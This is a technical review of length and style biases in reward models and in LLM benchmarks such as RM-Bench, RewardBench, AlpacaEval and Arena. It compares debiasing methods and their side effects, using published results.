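With three targets, a pair's patterning weight had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with how much longer its chosen response was than the rejected one, but with fifteen targets the correlation was close to zero. Among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no relation to lists, headings or capital letters, even though RM-Bench varies formatting as well as length.

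Wang and colleagues compared patterning to weighting by length alone. The length-based method gave less weight to pairs whose chosen response was longer and more to pairs whose rejected response was longer, on a scale matched to patterning's weights. Pairs with extreme length differences kept their normal weight. Each row comes from a single training run.

| Single run | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
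|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning, three targets | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length-only weights | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only model gains the most Hard accuracy, 30.0 points against 12.3 for patterning, but it is the worst of the three models on every other measure. Patterning is clearly more selective. However, the comparison doesn't show that patterning beats a good length correction, because nobody tuned the length-only weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a gentler version might have struck a better balance.

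The weights also worked on other models. Training Gemma 2 2B and 27B with the weights computed for the 9B model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but lowered their RewardBench 2 scores by 3.2 and 2.2 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, the Hard gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The transfer within the Gemma family suggests that the weights reflect something about the training data, not just quirks of one model. It doesn't show whether the gains depend on RM-Bench, which was both the target for the weights and the test in every case.

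### Two more methods, and how far to push them

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a small classifier to predict from the reward model's internal activity whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. At the same time, they train the reward model to rank responses correctly while making the classifier fail. A single weight sets how much making the classifier fail counts in training.

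They trained on the same public dataset as Wang and colleagues. Its rejected responses are longer on average than its chosen ones (707 tokens against 623, including the prompt). An ordinary reward model trained on it still gave higher scores to longer responses on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.53. So a length bias can appear even when the chosen responses are shorter on average.

| Debiasing strength | Easy | Normal | Hard | Reported overall |
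|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.93 | 73.59 | 47.88 | 69.35 |
| 10 | 74.85 | 71.29 | 64.41 | 70.18 |

At strength 10, Easy fell by 14 points, Hard rose by 16.5 and Normal fell by 2.3. In discussing their RM-Bench results, Li and colleagues say the Hard gain suggests that the model gives more weight to content. But in their study of the strength setting, they call strength 10 an "over-correction" that causes a significant drop in accuracy on RewardBench, and they use strength 1 for their main experiments. Someone tuning only to RM-Bench's overall score would have chosen 10. Even the overall gain is uncertain, because the three splits in the first row average 70.13, not the listed 69.35. Using 70.13 would shrink the gain from 0.83 points to 0.05.

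In another experiment, they planted a preference for bold text in the training data, then gave the reward model two copies of the same response, one in bold. An ordinary model picked the bold copy 89.0% of the time, and the debiased model picked it 51.2% of the time. Because the content is identical, the ideal rate is 50%, and anything lower is a bias against bold. Hard accuracy has no comparable point at which debiasing has gone too far, so a higher score always looks better.

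Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for individual neurons whose activity tracks one of five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. When the model scores a response, they hold those neurons at their median values, as if all responses were alike in these respects. They used 500 RewardBench items to choose how many neurons to edit and tested on the rest, which they divided into aligned and reversed pairs for each feature.

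They compared this with two length corrections that other researchers had proposed. One subtracts a fixed penalty for every character. The other, local regression, estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. The table gives their results for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3.

| Method | RewardBench, right answer longer | RewardBench, right answer shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard |
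|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 95.14 | 77.93 | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 |
| Local regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 |
| Neuron editing | 95.25 | 78.02 | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 |

Shinoda and colleagues present neuron editing as debiasing without a trade-off, because accuracy rose on both kinds of RewardBench pair. On FsfairX, though, the method avoided a trade-off mainly by changing very little. The percentages fit groups of 885 and 1,210 pairs, and if those are the sizes, FsfairX got only one more pair right in each. Its Hard accuracy on RM-Bench fell slightly. A smaller model, GRM, did somewhat better there, with Hard up by 1.9 points, Normal up by 0.4 and Easy down by 0.5.

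Local regression was the best correction for FsfairX on RewardBench. With it, the model judged about 15 fewer pairs correctly when the right answer was longer, and about 97 more when it was shorter. On RM-Bench, the method overcorrected, leaving the Hard score 20 points above the Easy score. Despite this reversal, the overall score barely changed, from 71.33 to 71.28.

### Estimating bias and discrimination separately

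Signal detection theory can put these results on one scale. Psychologists use it to separate a person's ability to perceive something from their readiness to say yes. The calculation below is not in any of the papers and uses only their published accuracies. It works like the earlier calculation with the invented models, but with a normal curve in place of the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the gap between the right response's score and the wrong one's is the sum of a quality advantage d, a style bonus b and random noise. The bonus helps the right response on Easy, hurts it on Hard and cancels out on Normal. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then:

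Easy = Φ(d + b), Normal = Φ(d), Hard = Φ(d − b)

Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

d = (z(Easy) + z(Hard)) / 2

b = (z(Easy) − z(Hard)) / 2

Here d estimates discrimination and b estimates style bias, with a negative b meaning a preference for the plainer style. For Wang and colleagues' ordinary model, 87.6% on Easy becomes 1.16 and 42.4% on Hard becomes −0.19, so d is 0.48 and b is 0.67. The next table compares ordinary training with three-target patterning.

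| RM-Bench category | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Style bias before | Style bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Chat | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Maths | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Safety, should refuse | 2.12 | 2.17 | 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Safety, should answer | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.56 | −0.59 |

Patterning removed about two thirds of the bias overall but did not improve the reward model's ability to tell better responses from worse ones. In chat, it reduced the bias to about zero without changing that ability, which is the result a debiasing method should aim for. In code, it changed neither. The bias changed sign on both kinds of safety prompt, but the estimates for prompts that call for a refusal are rough because accuracy on them is so close to 100%.

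The calculation assumes that the noise is normally distributed and equally large in all three splits, that the quality advantage is the same in each, and that style helps on Easy exactly as much as it hurts on Hard. It also treats each split as uniform, though style differences vary in size within each split, and the overall row combines subjects with very different biases.

We can check the model against normal accuracy, because the formulas for d and b don't use it. The model predicts an overall normal accuracy of 68.5% before patterning and 65.5% after, but the real figures were 70.6% and 69.1%. The loss of discrimination is therefore probably smaller than the table shows. Estimated from normal accuracy alone, d would be 0.54 before patterning and 0.50 after.

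A model with no style bias should have the same accuracy on all three splits. The patterned model fits this worst in chat, where it scored 65.5% on Easy, 74.3% on Normal and 65.9% on Hard. One possible reason is that the wrong chat answers are copies of right ones with errors planted in them. When the styles match, the two texts share most of their wording, and the error stands out. Another possibility, which would count against the method, is that the model still reacts to style but favours the richer version on some prompts and the plainer one on others, so the effects cancel only on average.

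### Refusals as a second bias

On safety prompts that should be answered, Easy accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%, and Normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response is a refusal and the chosen one is at least twice as long. Patterning gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and swapped the labels on 27% of them. Length explains about 60% of the reduction in weight, and the rest seems specific to refusals.

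A model trained on such data may learn to favour refusals in general. That would lower its accuracy in all three splits on prompts where a refusal is wrong, so the calculation would count a new bias as a lost ability to tell better responses from worse ones. On the other safety prompts, where a refusal is right, Normal and Hard accuracy rose slightly, which fits this explanation.

To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained. On the prompts that should be answered, Easy accuracy recovered to 83.0% and Normal to 87.7%. By the calculation above, discrimination returned to 1.21, almost its original level, and the bias shrank to −0.25. Across RM-Bench, Hard accuracy gained 14.6 points and Normal accuracy matched ordinary training, while the loss on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4 points. These results, from five training runs, are good evidence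 about the cause. But the change also tuned the method further to RM-Bench, since the problem had shown up in RM-Bench results.

### The other methods on the same scale

| Reward model and change | Discrimination | Style bias |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, SteerRM with independent pairs | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.64 → 0.41 |
| Skywork, SteerRM with RM-Bench pairs | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.64 → 0.32 |
| Skywork, crude subtraction | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.64 → −0.85 |
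| Gemma 2 9B, fifteen-target patterning | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.67 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B, length-only weights | 0.48 → 0.24 | 0.68 → −0.34 |
| Li and colleagues' method, strength 1 to strength 10 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.64 → 0.15 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.60 → 0.34 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 0.60 → 0.54 | 0.60 → −0.30 |
| FsfairX, neuron editing | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.62 |

No change in the table raised discrimination by more than 0.01. The milder changes reduced the bias and left discrimination roughly unchanged. The changes that produced the highest Hard accuracy lowered discrimination somewhat, and three of them reversed the bias.

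One result of fifteen-target patterning looks like better judgement. In chat, Normal accuracy rose by 4.5 points and estimated discrimination rose from 0.39 to 0.50. Reduced length bias could explain part of this gain, because the wrong chat answers tend to be longer. It can't easily explain the whole gain, since the three-target version removed far more of the length bias in chat but gained only 1.1 points on Normal. However, the chat category has only 129 prompts, and the method's targets came from the losses on those same prompts.

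Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, trained on a far larger collection of preference pairs, shows a clear rise in discrimination. Wang and colleagues reproduce its published scores of 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. Its estimated style bias is 0.23, the same as that of the three-target patterned model, but its discrimination is 1.75 instead of 0.40. RM-Bench alone can't show how much of the higher discrimination comes from better judgement and how much from training data that resembles the test.

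## Whether targeted fixes carry over to other tests and to use

A fix that raises a score on the benchmark with the quirk transfers successfully only if it also reduces the bias on prompts not used to build it, without lowering accuracy on a broad test. It should also help the reward model pick or train better responses than before, without increasing another bias. Few studies check all of this. Fein and colleagues come closest, having tested one method on five reward models, first on the quirk it targets and then on other material.

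### Removing a bias with a probe

Before a reward model gives a score, it turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h, which works like a point in space. Fein and colleagues look for the direction in this space that corresponds to verbosity:

1. Take maths questions that each have a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, and record h for every answer.
2. Average h over the verbose answers and over the concise ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
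3. Rescale the difference to a length of 1. The result, p, is called a probe.

They then remove that direction from every response the model scores:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h is how far h extends along p, and α sets how much of that to remove. The length fix uses α = 1, which removes all of it. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4).

The same formula can correct a bias of either sign. In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, written w·h, so the fix changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p). Verbose responses therefore lose points if the model rewards verbosity (w·p is positive) and gain points if it penalises verbosity (w·p is negative).

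Both cases occurred. The table shows how often each model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one on GSM8K, before and after the fix. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the wrong answers 184, and the padded correct answers 477.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
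| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa's 83.7% came almost entirely from its preference for long answers. Once the fix removed that preference, it scored slightly below chance on both kinds of answer.

The four newer models, which their developers had trained not to favor long answers, were biased against them. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell 25 points when the correct answer was padded. A reader may well prefer a concise correct answer to a padded one, but both should rank above a wrong answer.

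The probe recovered most of the loss in three of these models, but the improvement in Skywork Llama was not statistically significant. Because only the correct answers were padded, a new preference for long answers would also have raised the scores in the right-hand column. The probe does not seem to have created such a preference, since none of the newer models did better on padded answers than on concise ones after the fix.

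### The same probe on RewardBench 2

Fein and colleagues had tested the probe only on the kind of maths answers it came from. They then applied it unchanged to RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and general chat. For DeBERTa, the correlation between response length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. This is good evidence that a direction found in school maths answers captures something general about length.

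The newer models' results are harder to interpret. Their correlations between length and reward were also positive, ranging from 0.27 to 0.47, even though these models penalised padding in maths. The probe raised all four correlations slightly, with the largest rise in the AllenAI model, from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues expected a rise, since the probe was undoing a penalty on length. But someone who defined length bias as this correlation would conclude that the fix had made the models more biased. RewardBench 2 results can't be used to decide between these readings, because nobody knows what the correlation would be for a perfect judge.

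Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, which Fein and colleagues call non-inferior to the original at a margin of 5 points. In a non-inferiority test, researchers choose a margin and check whether the data rule out a loss larger than that. This is more informative than failing to find a significant difference, which can happen because a test is too small, but a wider margin supports a weaker conclusion.

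Five points is a generous margin. Fein and colleagues chose it to match the spread among the top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, so a fix could drop the leading model to about fifth place and still pass. Fifteen-target patterning lost 4.3 points on the same benchmark, which would also fall within the margin.

The results for individual models are more reassuring than the margin. The three Skywork models changed by −0.8, 0.0 and +0.1 points. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points, but it had started at 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four responses. The AllenAI model, which had gained the most of the newer models on padded maths answers, lost 1.9 points. The probe did little harm on RewardBench 2, but it didn't make any model noticeably more accurate.

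A second probe, for hedging, gave a similar result. All five reward models had penalized correct answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", which reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. The probe removed nearly all of this penalty. On RewardBench 2 it changed the preferred response in 257 cases, and GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the ones they replaced (3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40). The probe's effect on hedging therefore carried over to the new test, but mean accuracy stayed about the same.

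### Subtracting the length trend

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe an older fix that works on the scores alone. They assume that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from a batch of scored responses by local regression, the approach that Shinoda and colleagues tried on FsfairX. For each response, they fit a trend to the rewards of responses with similar lengths, giving the nearest lengths the most weight, and subtract the trend's value at that length from the response's reward.

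The method needs no labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. But it assumes that longer responses are no better on average. If they are better, the correction also removes part of the score that reflects real quality.

In August 2024, Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models. A variant that first applied a flat penalty for length raised the average score on the original RewardBench by 3.11 points. They fitted the trend to the benchmark's own 5,970 responses, which doesn't reveal the answers but does adapt the correction to the lengths of those responses.

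RewardBench also seems to favour this kind of fix, because the shorter answer was more often the right one in the part that Shinoda and colleagues used. Consistent with this, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues got their highest RewardBench score by subtracting about 1.4 times the estimated trend, which overcorrects and leaves a preference for short responses.

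Huang and colleagues also tested the correction in use. They had a chatbot write five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them with a reward model, and trained the chatbot to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. Training on corrected scores instead of the original ones raised the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in response length, by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 for Gemma 2 9B. The chatbots also lost less accuracy on eight other benchmarks.

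This is better evidence than the RewardBench gain, though a much simpler method, a flat penalty per character, did nearly as well. In one Llama setup, the win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the flat penalty and 50.5% with the fitted trend.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Testing a reward model this way is closer to actual use than testing it on fixed pairs, because developers do select answers like this. The reward model also has to compare answers to the same prompt from the same chatbot, so it can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. And with many answers to choose from, even a slight length bias can push the choice towards the longest or shortest.

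Fein and colleagues compared their probe with Huang and colleagues' calibration on this task. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The test sets were 512 held-out AlpacaEval prompts and 807 held-out GSM8K questions. In the table, an AlpacaEval win rate above 50% means that, after adjustment for length, a judge preferred the corrected reward model's chosen answers to the original's. The GSM8K columns give the share of chosen answers that were correct.

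| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, probe | AlpacaEval win rate, calibration | GSM8K, no fix | GSM8K, probe | GSM8K, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 46.2 | 48.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 51.7 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
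| Average | 51.1 | 49.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 61.2 |

The probe improved the AlpacaEval win rate for four of the five models. Among answers to the same prompt, it also reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, entirely because DeBERTa got about 29 more questions right. The other four models averaged 69.4% with and without the probe. The benefit in use for current reward models was therefore limited to three of them, which had win rates 1.5 to 1.8 points above parity.

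Reducing a measured bias evidently doesn't guarantee better choices. For the AllenAI model, the fix moved the correlation with length closer to zero as intended, from −0.061 to −0.011, but it made the results worse, with a win rate of only 46.2%.

These tests also used new probes. Because the best direction depends on the material, Fein and colleagues built a probe for AlpacaEval from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 other AlpacaEval prompts. They fitted the GSM8K probe to answers from 512 other questions. These results show that the method works on new kinds of text when the probe is rebuilt, but not that an existing probe carries over. Someone applying the method to legal questions would probably need to build and test a new probe.

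### Why the calibration did worse

The calibration succeeded by its own measure, cutting the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval answers pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the four newer models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

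An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose answers to one prompt have about 100 words and score about 1, while answers to another have about 500 words and score about 5. Within each prompt, length doesn't affect the score. A straight line fitted to all the answers rises by 0.01 points per word. Subtracting it lowers a 550-word answer's score by half a point relative to a 500-word answer to the same prompt, so the correction creates a bias against longer answers. A local trend is more flexible than a straight line, but subtracting it can create the same bias when many prompts have answers of similar lengths.

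On GSM8K the calibration had the opposite effect, leaving all five models with a preference for longer answers. One likely reason is that harder questions get longer answers and lower scores, so the pooled trend slopes downwards. Subtracting that trend adds a bonus for length.

The comparison is limited because Fein and colleagues designed one of the two methods and ran the calibration at its default strength, without tuning it for each reward model. The calibration helped in Huang and colleagues' own training experiment, which also compared answers to the same prompt. But they used older reward models, most of which had a strong length bias. Subtracting a rough estimate of the trend may help when the bias is large and may do harm when developers have already removed most of it.

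### Aiming for human levels of preference

All these methods need a target, and having no preference for a feature is often the wrong one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used human choices as the target. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, and three people compared each rewritten answer with a plainer version.

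They then measured the gap between how often reward models and people preferred the exaggerated version, and how often the model disagreed with the majority of people about each pair. These measures can give very different impressions of a bias. Models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure. They preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, which looks like a severe bias, but people usually preferred it too. For vagueness and jargon, models disagreed with people on over 50% of pairs.

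To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was always the rejected one. The average gap fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Overall performance on RewardBench held steady, so the correction did no harm by that measure, and comparison with the human baseline would have shown any overcorrection.

Disagreement on individual pairs fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. A model can match people's overall rate of preferring jargon while choosing it in the wrong pairs, so closing the gap doesn't by itself make the model a better judge. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise, since three votes are a rough guide to what people prefer. The training and test pairs both came from artificial rewriting, so the improvement may be smaller on ordinary responses.

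### When another bias gets worse

Some biases are hard to separate from useful information. Fein and colleagues built a probe for sycophancy, measured as a reward model's tendency to favour the user's suggested answer. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the probe reduced the rate at which wrong suggestions led Skywork Qwen 8B away from a right answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced the rate at which correct suggestions helped the model when it had been wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the AllenAI model, on maths questions, wrong suggestions became more harmful and right ones less helpful. A user's opinion is sometimes evidence about the answer, and one direction in the model's activity seems to represent agreement whether or not the user is right.

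Fixing one bias can change others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, tested this with social stereotypes in ten language models. They targeted race, gender, religion and profession one at a time, measuring all four each time. Two of their four methods subtract a direction from the model's activity, using the same formula as Fein and colleagues' probe. The other two edit the model's parameters or add instructions to the prompt.

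StereoSet gives a model a sentence about a person and three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotype over its opposite half the time and should rarely prefer the unrelated continuation. In the study, fixes aimed at one bias sometimes reduced it, but they often increased another or made the model less coherent. The religion results are less reliable than the others because that category has only 78 items, so a single changed choice moves the score by 1.3 points. The study tested ordinary language models rather than reward models, so it shows that these side effects are a real risk but not how common they are in reward models.

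In a more direct example, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with one of the newer Skywork reward models, subtracting a fixed number of points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They repeated each setting four times. They then tested the trained chatbot on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on TriviaQA, in which the chatbot writes its own answers.

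| Measure | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but with the larger penalty the chatbot gave more wrong answers and expressed more confidence in them. The chatbots trained without a penalty did about as well as the original model, so the penalty caused the change. Checking only response length and MMLU would have made the fix look successful.

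Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible because reward models often favour confident answers, and hedging makes answers longer. However, the rise in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy, and they didn't check whether confidence earned the extra reward. The size of the fall is also uncertain, as the 95% interval for final TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

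### How often anyone has checked

Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed test set can't reliably separate these outcomes. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, the same fix and identical results on every possible test-set measure. The cases differed only in the chatbot at the start of training. In one case the fix worked cleanly, and in another it worked but also changed a second bias. In the other two, quality didn't improve, with or without a change in another bias. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

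Test-set accuracy predicts results in use, but imperfectly. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy may therefore be enough to tell a strong reward model from a weak one, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a fix that adds a point or two has helped.

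They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. As Li and colleagues also point out, most earlier fixes for reward models either target a single bias or handle only simple linear relationships. Side effects on other biases are therefore an obvious thing to measure.

| Evidence from responses that a model selected or learned to write | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
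| Quality rose, but the work did not track a full set of other biases | 12 |
| No result that isolates the fix's effect on quality | 13 |

The best-of-N results above put Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' own probe in the first group. Patterning is in the last group because nobody has used its reward models to select answers or train a chatbot. None of the 30 works measured whether the resulting responses became more confident.

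Lamparth and colleagues count a fix as a clean success only if it improves quality without shifting any other unwanted feature. That standard is demanding, and a fix that falls short of it may still be worth using. But the check they recommend is fairly modest. Researchers would run the corrected reward model with at least two different chatbots, using best-of-N selection or a short round of training, and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy.

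## Scores that are corrected for length and style

Benchmark designers can also correct every model's score in the same way, without changing the models. The best-known example is AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots.

AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to a chatbot and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers to each instruction and outputs the probability that it prefers the chatbot's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

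Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the original test did not correct for length because people also tended to prefer longer answers in the data its designers analysed. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that longer answers could raise a score in ways that probably would not have swayed people.

### The regression behind the corrected score

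Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. To estimate this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first term is the general difference between the model m and the baseline b. The second is the effect of length, where L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and φ_m is how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this model. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values represent how much that difficulty affects each model.

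The corrected win rate is the average probability of a win across instructions, computed with the length term set to zero. Suppose that on one instruction an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ_m is 1 and the other two terms add up to −0.5. The length term is then 0.76, so the log-odds are −0.5 + 0.76 = 0.26, a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.5, a 38% chance.

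Each model gets its own regression, and the models share only the instruction difficulties. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the older scores.

### Brief and wordy answers from the same model

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
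|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the two prompts shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7, and for Mixtral it almost vanished. The other models improved less. Claude 2.1's gap fell only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. The correction also raised these models' win rates, so their gaps shrank relative to those win rates. Averaged over models, the spread across prompts fell from about 25% of the win rate to 10%.

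Claude 2.1 had a length-controlled win rate of 25.3% with no special prompt, so adding one sentence that asked for detail raised it by 5 points. A method that reports a gain of that size may have done little more than lengthen the answers. But nobody knows how large a gap should remain after the correction, because detailed answers differ from concise ones in content as well as length, and some of them may be better.

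The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for an improvement is only suggestive, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07. Arena did not correct its votes for length at the time, so if the improvement is real, AlpacaEval's judge probably favored long answers more than people did.

Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally moved up. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The biggest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias. But reward models commonly favoured long answers at the time, so ordinary RLHF could have produced the same pattern even if developers never looked at AlpacaEval.

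### Why the length coefficient needs a penalty

Developers can also exploit the correction itself. Suppose a developer cuts nearly all of a chatbot's answers to a few characters and leaves intact only those that beat the baseline at a similar length. Almost all of the chatbot's losses then come from very short answers, so the regression attributes them to length and predicts a high win rate for answers as long as the baseline's.

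When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. They therefore regularised the length coefficient, φ_m, by penalising large values during fitting. The regression then attributes poor results to the quality of the model first, and uses length only to explain what is left over. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on the scores of ordinary models.

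The manipulated score is still more than three times the raw score. A heavier penalty would lower the manipulated score further, but would also leave more of the judge's length bias in all the other scores.

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. Length balancing calculates separate win rates for instructions where the model's answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then averages the two. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

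| Score | Spread across prompts | Points gained by truncation | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 | 0.95 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 | 0.98 |

Balancing does badly under truncation because a few good long answers can make up half of the score. Normalisation does better under truncation than the regression, but somewhat worse on the other two measures.

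### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced a correction called style control in *Does style matter?* (August 2024).

Style control adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of each answer in tokens, and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and list elements. For each feature, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers, divides it by their sum, and rescales the result to a standard spread. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, whereas answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The model is then:

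log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z values are the four style differences, and the γ values are their estimated effects. Rescaling the β values gives the style-controlled ratings.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer would win an otherwise even match about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long. The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

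AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model. Arena estimates one effect for all models, so a single developer can do little to distort it. But this shared correction penalizes a model whose answers are long because they show useful working as much as it penalizes one that pads its answers.

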